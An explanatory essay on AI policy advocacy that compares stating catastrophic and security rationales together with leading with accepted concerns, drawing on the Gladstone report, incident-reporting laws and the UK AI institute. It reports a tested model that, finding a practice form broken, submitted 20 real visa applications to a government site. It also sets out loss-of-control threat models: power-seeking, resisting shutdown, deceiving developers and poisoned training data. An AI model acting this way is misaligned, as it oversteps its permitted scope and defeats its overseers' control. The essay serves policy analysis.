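# Stating catastrophic and security reasons together, or leading with accepted concerns, in AI policy advocacy

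## What are the two strategies, and how can their results be compared?

Some people want governments to regulate artificial intelligence to protect workers, children or consumers, and some because they worry about hackers and hostile states. Others, including several of the scientists who built the field, want regulation because advanced AI could kill very large numbers of people or end human control of events. This last argument is the catastrophic rationale, and its supporters disagree about whether to present it to policymakers.

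One strategy is open dual-rationale advocacy, in which advocates give the catastrophic rationale and a security rationale in the same document or meeting. The security rationale is that a state needs a policy to protect itself from attack, theft or rivals, for example from AI-aided cyber or biological weapons. The firm Gladstone AI took this approach in its 2024 assessment for the US State Department. The other strategy is leading with accepted frames, in which advocates first present the issue through a concern the audience already holds, such as jobs, child safety or national security, and give the catastrophic rationale later or not at all.

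The categories overlap somewhat. Most legislators already care about national security, so an advocate who fears extinction but talks only about foreign spies is raising an accepted concern, even though it is also a security reason. Some authors also describe catastrophic risk itself in security terms. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* grades the danger on a scale that ends in large-scale harm to "human, economic, and national security".

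### What the catastrophic rationale is about

Loss of control means that AI systems act against their developers' intentions and people cannot stop or correct them. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms humans at nearly all mental work. People usually worry about the two together, because a system that outthinks its overseers could presumably also evade their control.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a large expert review, uses "loss of control" only for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This would require AI systems that are able to undermine human control, tend to use that ability, and operate in a setting that gives them the access to do harm. Experts disagree about how likely this is. Some find human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never gain the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the behaviour in time.

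Some definitions of loss of control are less strict. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, compared definitions and found no consensus. Gladstone used the term for a system so capable that it "escapes all human efforts to contain its impact". A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal included a system that behaves contrary to its instructions, which, read literally, covers many ordinary software failures. Stix and colleagues propose three grades: "deviation" (some harm, easily contained), "bounded" loss of control, and a "strict" form that ends in extinction. They worry that without such grades, people will raise false alarms over small events and make the strict form sound like fantasy.

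In Washington, "superintelligence" now also refers to AI systems that already exist. Raunak and Cihon's slides for a meeting of US officials on AI failures on 14 May 2026 were titled *AI Incident Management* (2026). By November, NIST, the federal standards agency, was describing the same meeting in *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) as one about "super intelligence", by which it meant existing AI systems. An official who uses the term has therefore not necessarily accepted the catastrophic rationale.

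### The 2023 statement

The dispute over what to say in public largely took its present form on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement. It said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists signatories including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

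The organisers wrote in a preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), that people found it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks and that a short statement might open up discussion. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said that many people would express such concerns privately, according to Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. The statement was therefore first of all a way to make these concerns public. In the press release, Hendrycks also named malicious use and misinformation as risks to deal with now, and he did not ask anyone to drop other subjects.

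Critics read the statement as a call to put extinction risk first. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology. Dylan Baker, of the Distributed AI Research Institute, told Popular Science that the statement was "self-serving hype" that drew regulators away from concrete harms. The researcher Deborah Raji, quoted in Vice, asked why something had to be an "existential risk" to matter. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender later made the fullest version of the case in Scientific American. Their article, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, argued that regulators should spend their time on harms such as wrongful arrests, wage theft and deepfake pornography.

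This argument combines two claims, that the extinction risk is imaginary and that talking about it uses up attention that other harms need. The second claim could be true or false whether or not the risk is real, and researchers have since tested it in experiments.

### Which reasons to disclose, and which to put first

An advocate with a catastrophic fear makes two choices, and people often argue as though there were only one. The advocate decides which reasons to disclose, and also which reason comes first. Together the choices give four cases:

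- **Accepted frame only.** The audience hears about jobs or children and never hears about catastrophe.
- **Accepted frame first.** The audience hears about jobs or children, then about catastrophe.
- **Both reasons together.** The audience hears the catastrophic and security rationales side by side.
- **Catastrophe only.** The audience hears about extinction or loss of control and nothing else.

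Advocates conceal their motives when the audience has no fair chance of learning them. An advocate can lead with a near-term concern without concealing anything, for example by opening a meeting with cyberattacks and explaining loss of control twenty minutes later. Even raising only an accepted concern, such as fraud, can be honest if the advocate sincerely cares about it, has been asked to testify about it, and says openly elsewhere that extinction is the larger worry.

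*Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, by Soares, is the best-known attack on accepted frames. It criticizes people who "hide their views" about superintelligence and talk instead about job loss or AI-assisted bioterrorism. This charge of dishonesty applies to some advocates who use only an accepted frame, but not to those who merely put it first. Soares also objects that there may not be enough time to lead people gradually from familiar problems to superintelligence, and this objection does apply to advocates who put the accepted frame first.

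Real documents don't fit the four cases neatly. On 16 September 2026, a coalition sent Senate leaders a letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The signatories gave both reasons together, warning of "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity" and appealing to national security a paragraph later. Near the end, they added an accepted concern by asking for attention to child chatbot safety.

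### One reporting duty, justified in four ways

Suppose a legislator wants to require AI companies to report serious incidents to the government. Almost everyone in the debate could support that requirement, but they would write different laws. The table gives a plausible draft for each case, using child safety as the accepted concern.

| Case | Reason given | What counts as an incident | Who must report |
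|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted frame only | Chatbots are hurting children | A child comes to harm after using an AI product | Any company offering the product |
| Accepted frame first | Chatbots are hurting children, and AI may later escape control | Harm to a child, plus a separate category for control failures | Product companies for harm to children, model developers for control failures |
| Both reasons together | AI could arm attackers or escape control | Help with weapons, major cyberattacks, stolen models, evasion of controls | Developers of the most powerful models |
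| Catastrophe only | People could lose control of AI for good | An event from which people might not regain control | The few developers able to build such a system |

A real event shows how much the wording matters. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that Anthropic told a model under test to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. In May and August, the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them and said that its systems were never compromised.

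Nothing reportable happened under the child-safety draft. The same is probably true under any law built around harm that people have already suffered. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the EU's AI Act counts deaths, serious damage to health or property, disrupted infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights, but not near misses. Such a law does require many parties to report. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), the Act requires reports from both the companies that provide "high-risk" systems and the organisations that use them, but only from the providers of the riskiest general-purpose models.

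Leading with national security alone would produce a different law, but in this case that law might not have required Anthropic to report either. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) classes frontier AI development as "security-critical", along with nuclear power and aviation, and proposes mandatory reporting after deployment, while Anthropic was still testing its model.

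The draft that puts the accepted frame first could cover the visa forms under its category for control failures. A 2024 proposal to the British government by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, had a similarly broad list, which included harm from AI companions and misuse in developing biological weapons. But a committee can strike the control category from the draft and still pass what looks like a complete child-safety law.

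California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, is the nearest real law to the draft with both reasons together. In the findings, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, legislators named AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control in a single clause. The duty falls on developers whose models took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. They have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone faces imminent death or serious injury. Four kinds of event qualify:

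- access to, or theft of, a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which legislators defined as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident;
- loss of control that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

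Under the law, only deception can trigger a report before anyone is hurt. The visa model hurt nobody, and Hoefer describes no deception of Anthropic, so this episode probably falls outside the law, even though the law was written expressly with loss of control in mind.

The catastrophe-only draft is much further off. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) is deliberately limited to scenarios that pose catastrophic or existential risk. A reporting duty triggered only by such scenarios would produce hardly any reports, and the first might come too late to be useful.

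But someone with the same fear could draft the opposite law, one that requires reports of every early sign. A definition close to that already exists, and two security agencies helped to write it. In October 2026 the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA joined the standards agency NIST in issuing voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise limits its operator imposed. Hoefer notes that such an incident counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the company, and thinks the visa applications look a lot like one.

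So the stated reason influences the definition but doesn't settle it, and other choices influence it too. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) studied nine safety-critical industries and found that systems for learning from accidents and systems for punishing those responsible tend to need opposite designs, because companies report less candidly to an agency that can fine them.

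### What would count as success

The strategies should be compared on at least five outcomes, since a strategy can do well on one and badly on another. Attention is the easiest to win. It includes press coverage and salience, which is how important people consider an issue relative to others, whatever their position on it. Support means that people or legislators back a measure. Getting laws passed is much harder. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

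The fourth outcome is whether a law addresses the feared danger. For someone who fears loss of control, a law on deepfakes may be worth having and still fail this test. The last outcome is whether the law survives repeal, amendment and, in the United States, federal override of state rules. The signatories of the September letter were concerned about override when they asked Congress not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal standards.

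Tying any of these outcomes to a strategy is difficult because other things change at the same time, as they did in the autumn of 2026. The message to Congress had become blunter, but Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies had also begun signing alongside AI safety groups. The signatories cited a summer of incidents involving AI agents and several whistleblower accounts. Anthropic's disclosures followed in October, and after the election Democrats were due to take control of Congress in January. By 4 December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious bills on frontier AI, none of them law. Frank talk of extinction may have helped produce those bills, but any of the other changes could have been a major cause.

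Comparing results is even harder because advocates choose their message to suit the listener. A campaigner who senses that a senator already worries about superintelligence will speak openly about it, but may talk about fraud to a sceptical senator. If the worried senator then signs on, people may credit openness for a view the senator already held. Advocates may also become more open because events have made it safe to do so, in which case the events caused both the change in message and the result.

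Comparison is also difficult because outsiders can't distinguish an advocate who privately fears extinction but speaks only about jobs from one who cares only about jobs. Nobody can therefore make a full list of "accepted frame only" campaigns, so nobody can work out how often they succeed.

Experiments avoid part of the problem, because a researcher who randomly assigns people different messages can be fairly sure that the message caused any difference in their answers. But experiments measure attention and support among individuals, which are very different from a vote in Congress. For laws, the evidence consists mostly of who argued what, in what order, and the reasons legislators gave.

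## What did the Gladstone assessment tell the State Department, and what came of it?

Gladstone AI is a small firm that briefs government officials on artificial intelligence. In February 2024 it gave the US State Department a long report warning that enemies could turn advanced AI into a weapon and that the companies building it could lose control of it. Gladstone called both national security risks and asked for sweeping new rules, including a legal limit on the computing power anyone could use to train a model.

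### How a nonproliferation office came to pay for it

The brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris used to run an AI startup. They told VentureBeat, in *Action plan long in the making provides policy guidelines*, that they first worried about AI in 2019, when OpenAI released the language model GPT-2. After its successor came out a year later, they became convinced that models would keep improving as companies made them bigger. They left the startup, studied AI safety and began briefing security officials in the United States, Canada and Britain. They founded Gladstone with Mark Beall, a former Defense Department official.

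According to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, officials at the early briefings agreed that the risks were significant but said that another team was responsible for them. In late 2021 the brothers found an office that accepted responsibility, the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which works on chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. Jeremie Harris and Beall briefed the bureau, and in October 2022 it put out a tender for a report to help it decide whether to add AI to the list of risks it monitors. Gladstone won the $250,000 contract.

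Gladstone had done much of its persuading before it wrote the report, and before ChatGPT came out that November. Jeremie Harris told VentureBeat that, in that period, they could relay safety researchers' concerns to "basically any policymaker" and get a serious hearing, as long as they explained them clearly. After ChatGPT, he said, the debate polarised, with big technology companies lobbying for light rules and others demanding an unrealistic complete halt. Harris is a consultant describing his own success, and the officials who listened mostly did nothing. Still, his account suggests that frank talk about loss of control didn't put officials off while few other people were paying attention.

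The research took 13 months and more than 200 conversations with government officials, cloud companies, safety organisations and people at the leading AI companies. In GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*, Jeremie Harris said that the team had also sought out sceptics, and that government experts on weapons of mass destruction had looked for weak points in the draft recommendations during workshops. Gladstone dated the report 26 February 2024 and published it on 11 March. The first page carries a disclaimer that the views are the authors' own and not those of the State Department or the US government.

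### Two dangers, one category

The Gladstone assessment, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), begins its executive summary with the claim that advanced AI is creating new risks like those of weapons of mass destruction. It divides these risks into weaponization and loss of control.

Weaponization requires a human attacker. The companies are racing each other, so they spend too little on security. A rival state or criminal group steals a model, or downloads one that a company has published, and uses it to plan a biological attack or take down a power grid.

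Loss of control doesn't require an enemy. The companies say they are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the Gladstone assessment defines as a system that outperforms people in every economically and strategically important domain. If such a system ended up with a goal its developers didn't intend, it would tend to seek power and resist shutdown even without malice, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more power and harder to reach after being switched off. In a passage quoted by VentureBeat, the assessment describes such a system as dangerous "simply because it is a highly competent optimizer".

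The assessment had weaker evidence for loss of control. *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (Krietzberg, 2024) quotes its concession that there was "no direct empirical evidence" that a future AGI would behave dangerously. There was also none that it would behave safely. The assessment relied on theory, guided by experiments on weaker systems.

The executive summary says little about extinction, which may surprise readers who know the report from its headlines. Apart from titles in the bibliography, the word appears once, in a footnote that defines catastrophic risks as "up to and including events that would lead to human extinction". The famous phrase "extinction-level threat to the human species" comes from the full report. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, quotes it as a warning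 about losing control of general AI systems and doesn't connect it to weaponization. Journalists were less specific; the first sentence of TIME's story presents extinction as the worst case of "substantial national security risks", without identifying which danger would cause it.

Gladstone gave two reasons for concern with different causes, since one involves an attacker and the other involves a machine that nobody can stop, but it put both in the category of harm that its client dealt with. It described the commission as an assessment of "proliferation and security risk from weaponized and misaligned AI", as quoted in beSpacific's *An Action Plan to increase the safety and security of advanced AI*. A misaligned system pursues goals its developers didn't intend, so the study covered loss of control, but under a heading that a nonproliferation office could act on.

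It isn't dishonest to call loss of control a national security problem, since an AI system that escaped control and killed many Americans would obviously be one. The Gladstone assessment explained how this could happen without any foreign enemy. It also linked loss of control to weaponization, because both become harder to prevent as powerful models and chips spread. But the security label leaves unclear how much worse one danger might be than the other. An official who read only the summary and skipped the footnotes could conclude that AI was about as bad as another kind of weapon.

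In *On the Gladstone Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) went through the full report section by section and thought this kind of translation was unavoidable. He praised the report's advice on educating policymakers and argued that it is needed because nearly everyone in national security can imagine only specific and tangible scenarios, and many can imagine only a foreign human enemy. In his view, advocates therefore have to stress those threats, even though he believes most of the risk lies elsewhere. He thought the tangible threats were enough to justify many of the right policies, but he expected the details to differ.

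### Which danger supports which proposal

Harris and colleagues arranged their proposals in five "lines of effort", starting with steps the president could take within one to three years and ending with international law. They seldom tied a proposal to one danger alone, but the two dangers don't justify all of the proposals equally well.

| Line of effort | Main proposals | Support from weaponization | Support from loss of control |
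|---|---|---|---|
| Interim safeguards | An observatory to track AI, temporary rules for developers, a task force to enforce them, controls on chip exports | Strong: keeps models and chips away from attackers | Strong: slows the race while researchers work on control |
| Preparedness | Training for officials, a list of warning signs, contingency plans | Strong | Moderate: helps only if people can still respond |
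| Research and standards | Federal money for safety and security research, including research on aligning AGI | Moderate: mostly the security part | Strong |
| Domestic law | A licensing agency, civil and criminal liability, emergency powers | Strong for protecting models from theft, weak for banning their development | Strong, including for a ban |
| International law | A treaty, an agency to monitor compliance, joint control of the chip supply chain | Strong for controlling chips, weaker for limiting America's own models | Strong: an uncontrollable system is dangerous whoever builds it |

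The difference is clearest in the proposed rules on computing power. The Gladstone assessment proposed a new regulator, the Frontier AI Systems Administration, which would sort models into tiers by the number of operations used to train them. In the example that Mowshowitz reproduces, the second tier starts at 10^23 operations. The third starts at 10^24, or at a score of 70% on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test of knowledge. Developers in this tier would need a licence and have to guard the model's weights. The fourth starts at 10^25, and nobody would be allowed to train a model that large.

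The two upper tiers have different justifications. For the third tier, the Gladstone assessment makes a security argument about theft, saying that a leak of the weights would be "an irreversible event that could create significant national security risk". It considers fourth-tier models too dangerous to develop because people might lose control of them. Without this catastrophic rationale, the ban on fourth-tier models loses its main support, because an official who worried only about foreign rivals might well want American companies to build them as fast as possible, under strong security.

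These numbers were very low. Mowshowitz cites an estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4, which OpenAI had already been selling for a year. That would put the model at about twice the limit. He agreed with the tiers but thought a ban should start no lower than 10^27 and would more likely end up at 10^28, which is 100 to 1,000 times the example's limit. Even the reporting duty in California's SB 53 starts higher than the example's ban, at 10^26.

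Edouard Harris replied that critics had misread this part. He wrote that the thresholds were all examples of how a regulator could calculate a consistent set, not recommendations, because any fixed number would soon be out of date. TIME had called the limit an example, though its reporter described it as just above GPT-4's level rather than below it. Mowshowitz accepted the correction but thought people would inevitably treat the numbers as a proposal. He was surely right, because the table would have made the leading product on the market illegal.

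The method behind the numbers came from arms control, where "breakout" time means how long a country would need to build a nuclear bomb if it decided to. Harris and colleagues defined AI breakout as the time someone would need to train a system from scratch that equals the current best. Their example was designed to keep this at 18 months for a model like GPT-4, under worst-case assumptions. Regulators could choose how much warning they wanted and work backwards to a limit on computing power. But researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power, and Harris and colleagues acknowledged that this could eventually make such limits impractical. According to TIME, they suggested that the agency explore blocking publication of research that makes training more efficient, while conceding that this might hurt American industry and prove unworkable.

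Under the assessment's proposed liability rules, developers would owe a duty of care to prevent accidental harm and to keep their models secure, and the worst violations would be crimes. The assessment also called on the government to urgently consider whether to outlaw publishing the weights of powerful models, possibly with jail time for offenders. In an emergency, officials could suspend a company's licence or halt AI development generally, and companies could sue afterwards for their losses if the halt turned out to be unjustified.

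The Gladstone assessment's international proposals are its least developed. It called for a treaty, an International AI Agency to check compliance, and an agreement among allies to control the chip supply chain. Mowshowitz complained that it never explained why China would sign the treaty or what the United States would do if China refused.

### "A lot of hype, but a good plan"

The extinction warning dominated the coverage. TIME, which had an advance copy, put "extinction-level" in its headline, as did CNN in Egan's *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene*. Fox Business ran *US-funded report issues urgent AI warning of 'uncontrollable' systems turning on humans*. Most people who heard of the report knew it as the extinction report, though its summary has one footnote on extinction. Journalists can separate the catastrophic and security rationales in a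 headline, so advocates who pair them to make the catastrophic one sound more sober may not succeed.

Some people then attacked the headline. VentureBeat's *Money and politics continue to merge in AI safety* reports that William Falcon, who runs the AI company Lightning AI, mocked the idea that open-source AI would cause an "extinction level event", which he attributed to TIME. The assessment had made the narrower argument that anyone with a model's weights can cheaply remove its safety training, and that nobody can recall the weights once they are public. Edouard Harris told TIME that open source was "overall massively positive for the world" and that the team had spent a long time looking for ways to avoid the recommendation.

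Other critics separated the two rationales. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told Krietzberg that he saw "a lot of hype" but also genuine dangers. Bader thought AGI was a long way off, but he liked the proposals to secure the AI supply chain and saw merit in all five lines of effort. He doubted that governments could make the rules work, though, and wanted more attention to bias and deepfakes. The security rationale gave him a reason to support much of the plan without accepting the catastrophic argument, as advocates who use it hope it will.

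The argument worked less well with Joel Meyer, who had set up the first AI task force at the Department of Homeland Security and now worked for an AI company. In Nextgov's *Former DHS AI official comments on new extinction-level event study*, Meyer called the extinction risk "quite alarmist" but accepted that malicious use of AI endangered safety and security. Meyer still opposed "onerous restrictions" on the most advanced systems on security grounds, because other countries were developing AI too and the United States would fall behind.

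Other doubts about the proposed regulator were more practical. Greg Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told TIME that the government was "extremely unlikely" to ban large training runs unless some outside shock changed its approach. The government already used computing thresholds, but only to decide who had to report. Mowshowitz, who wanted regulation, faulted the assessment for omitting what he considered the best arguments against regulation, which were that regulators often do their job badly and that large companies often learn to turn the rules to their advantage.

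The sharpest criticism was about evidence. The Gladstone assessment reported that people at the leading AI companies put the chance of an AI incident with "global and irreversible effects" during 2024 at 4% to 20%. According to Krietzberg, one of the Harris brothers later wrote on X that only five to ten people had answered. "You could get more representative data than this with a twitter poll," one commenter wrote. As Egan notes, the report does warn that these estimates were informal and probably biased. The question was also too vague. Mowshowitz asked whether an AI campaign that swung a presidential election would count. No obvious catastrophe followed in 2024, which is consistent with forecasts of 4% to 20%.

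The anonymous interviews had a similar problem. The Gladstone assessment quoted insiders who said their companies had no adequate defence against loss of control, and Mowshowitz counted three of them. A sceptic could assume that these were the three most worried people out of 200, so Mowshowitz wanted to know what share of all the interviewees agreed. The interviewees probably needed anonymity to speak candidly, since they could lose their jobs for talking, but the assessment could have included totals without naming anyone. Mowshowitz already believed most of what it reported and still concluded that nothing in it should change an informed doubter's mind. He thought it might help newcomers, who could feel that a report with government backing gave them permission to take the subject seriously.

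Some people questioned the authors' motives. The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt pointed out that Edouard Harris had once called the paperclip maximizer (a thought experiment about an AI that destroys everything to make paperclips) "a very deep and interesting question" on an AI safety forum. Beall had left the firm to start a political fundraising group for AI safety, which he launched the day the report came out. Jeremie Harris answered in VentureBeat that Gladstone had taken no outside funding, that the State Department had wanted a neutral technical source, and that the firm had no say in the timing of Beall's launch.

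### Access and attention, but little sign of adoption

Gladstone clearly had access to government. A government office paid for its analysis, and experts from several agencies criticised the drafts. The report also got attention, and other campaigners could cite it, as MIRI did when it argued for halting development altogether. The phrase "commissioned by the State Department" makes the report sound authoritative despite its disclaimer.

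The bureau had commissioned the report to help it decide whether to monitor AI alongside nuclear and biological dangers. When TIME asked what it had decided, the department didn't answer. An official confirmed to Egan that the department had commissioned the report and stressed that the report didn't represent the government's views. The White House responded by praising the executive order President Biden had signed the previous October, and promised nothing new.

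It is hard to connect any later bill or order to the report. Some policies resemble its proposals, but that is poor evidence of influence, because Biden's executive order had already required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations months before the report came out, and export controls on AI chips also came before the report. Gladstone's earlier briefings may have contributed to these policies, but so may the advice of many other people.

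The most ambitious proposals failed. Congress has not created a licensing agency or banned training above any threshold. In July 2025 the Trump administration moved in nearly the opposite direction. Its plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), was to remove regulations and encourage open-source AI, although it also supported testing models for dangers. Washington was still looking for a federal approach in June 2026, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). That month, one leading AI company proposed a framework that would strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that evaluates advanced models. Such a body serves some of the purposes of Gladstone's observatory but falls far short of an agency that could refuse a licence.

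None of this shows that giving both rationales was a mistake. A ban on training models like GPT-4 would have failed in 2024 with almost any justification, and no other report recommended the same measures on security grounds alone.

### What the authors did next

The Harris brothers kept both rationales but changed the remedy. In February 2025 they discussed AI in national security and warfare on television (Fox News, *Gladstone AI CEOs outline how artificial intelligence will become ‘critical’*). Two months later, *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), their second long report, described how the government could run or support a project to build superintelligence. They had interviewed more than 100 specialists, including former special forces operators who toured a data centre with them. One operator estimated that a strike on a key component would cost less than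 $20,000, and the centre's security lead said that restoring the facility would take at least six months.

Most of this second report is about China. The brothers believed that Chinese intelligence had almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab, and that the United States therefore had no real lead to lose. They wanted the United States to delay China's progress, secure its own labs and only then pursue a superintelligence it could control.

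Loss of control still has its own chapter. The brothers wrote that alignment researchers typically put the chance of losing control of a superintelligence at 10% to 80%, based on talks with 12 current or former researchers. They also made a tighter case than in 2024 for treating the two dangers together. If a spy can tamper with a model's training data, for example, the model may appear obedient while secretly serving someone else, so nobody can be sure of controlling a system that isn't secure. A longer lead over China would also give researchers more time to solve the control problem, and perhaps the option of not building superintelligence at all.

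The international plans changed the most. The 2024 assessment called for a treaty and an agency to enforce it. By 2025 the brothers reported that no national security professional they had spoken to took cooperation with China or Russia seriously, and they mentioned technology for verifying agreements mainly as something to have "in an ideal world". They had first used the same two dangers to argue for a cap on everyone's AI, and now used them to argue for staying ahead, the kind of plan that critics fear will feed an arms race. The brothers may have changed their minds because they learned more about China, but they had also spent years talking to security officials, and by then their remedy looked much like what those officials already believed.

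Beall went into politics with a new group, Americans for AI Safety, which aimed to get a safety law through Congress by the end of 2024. Congress passed no such law. He then became president of government affairs at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk to technologists, he urged Silicon Valley and Washington to work together or risk losing the lead in AGI to authoritarian states.

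Beall gave both rationales again on 25 June 2025, when he told the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party that the United States was in two races (hearing transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025). One was the familiar contest with China for economic and military advantage. The other was the race towards superintelligence, which he called "humanity against time", because people might lose control of what they built. He asked for a classified programme to measure both loss-of-control and weaponization risk, and for narrow talks with China if uncontrollable systems seemed close. He didn't ask for a licensing agency or a limit on training. He also recommended "deregulation and acceleration" to get American AI into use, language that would have been very out of place in the 2024 plan.

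Committee members responded to different parts of Beall's testimony. The chairman, John Moolenaar, asked him about chip smuggling. Representative Jill Tokuda, quoted in Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, told him that his testimony made clear that superintelligence was "one of the largest existential threats that we face". Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi announced that he was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI systems to be aligned with human values. He said this in his opening statement, before Beall had spoken, so the testimony did not prompt it, though Beall may have influenced him earlier.

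By the following spring, some legislators were raising the catastrophic rationale unprompted. Rep. Dave Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) describes a House roundtable on 16 April 2026 at which Representative Eli Crane, a Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked the panel whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Beall, who was on the panel, warned that the country could lose its competitive edge in AI if Congress failed to act on national security concerns. The article covers his remarks in a single sentence, so he may have said more about loss of control.

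## How have government AI institutes presented catastrophic and security risks?

By the time Gladstone, an outside adviser to government, delivered its report, Britain and the United States had each set up a public body called the AI Safety Institute to study many of the same dangers. Scientists at these institutes test advanced models, mostly with the developers' cooperation, and tell ministers and officials what they find, but they don't license or ban anything.

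By the middle of 2025, Britain and the United States had both removed "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. Britain replaced it with "security" and the United States with "standards and innovation". Whether the institutes' scientists kept working on loss of control under the new names is relevant to the claim that catastrophic concerns fare better when presented within an accepted frame.

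### Britain goes from safety to security

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government launched the UK's AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at an international AI summit at Bletchley Park. Its founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), says the institute's mission is to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The paper describes misuse first, then harms to society such as biased advice, and then some experts' fear that humanity could lose control of advanced systems, "with potentially catastrophic and permanent consequences".

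They planned to test models for four things, in this order:

- **Dual-use capabilities.** Could a model help someone commit cybercrime, spread disinformation or acquire weapons?
- **Societal impacts.** Does it give biased answers, invade privacy, harm people psychologically or damage trust in institutions?
- **Safety and security of the system.** Do its safeguards hold up when someone attacks them?
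- **Loss of control.** Can it deceive its operators, copy itself to other machines or adapt when people try to intervene?

The plan named loss of control as a risk, though Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, conceded in the foreword that some of the risks were "contentious and polarising". She also borrowed a line from the wartime codebreaker I. J. Good that it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously. The founding paper put both safety and security in scope and argued that only governments could run some national security tests, because they require very sensitive knowledge.

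Donelan's Labour successor, Peter Kyle, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, gave chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples of serious risks, all of which involve people misusing AI. Loss of control was no longer listed, and the release said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle nevertheless promised that the institute's work "won't change".

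Ten days later, in a statement to Parliament titled *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) mentioned some of the risks he had previously left out. He repeated the list of misuses but added a warning from the International AI Safety Report that risks might also come "from the models themselves". He wrote that Britain could not afford to ignore these risks and that the institute would be "critical to this mission". He gave the same warning in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science committee. Kyle never used the phrase "loss of control", but readers who knew the debate would have recognised that he was referring to it.

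The AI Security Institute's own staff were more direct. The fourth of the six priorities they listed after the renaming, "autonomous systems", covers AI "taking harmful action without meaningful human oversight".

| Document | Risks, in order | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Founding paper, November 2023 | Dual-use capabilities, societal impacts, weak safeguards, loss of control | Stated |
| Press release, 14 February 2025 | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse | Absent |
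| Kyle's statement, 24 February 2025 | The same misuses, then risks from the models themselves | Implied |
| The institute's own list after the renaming | Cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience, human influence | Stated |

Loss of control was fourth on the institute's list both before and after the change, and the main difference was in what ministers told the public. Some wording also changed in smaller ways. In 2023 the government worried that human overseers might no longer be capable of "effectively constraining the system's behaviour". The later definition of autonomous systems starts with "the misuse of AI systems escalating out of control", so even there human misuse comes first. The current mission, according to the AI Security Institute, is to give governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", which no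 longer mentions humanity or any particular danger.

### What Britain dropped

Bias clearly lost priority under the new name. Kyle told Parliament that the name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on". That is hard to reconcile with the founding paper, which put biased outputs and systemic discrimination under the second of its four headings. He said his department handled these problems elsewhere, through its work on AI assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge.

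Still, he may have been giving up planned work more than an existing programme. The AI Security Institute keeps a dated list of its blog posts, and none of the titles or summaries from before the renaming mentions bias. The institute also continued its other work on society, and has since studied whether chatbots misinform voters, how AI persuades people, and why models flatter their users.

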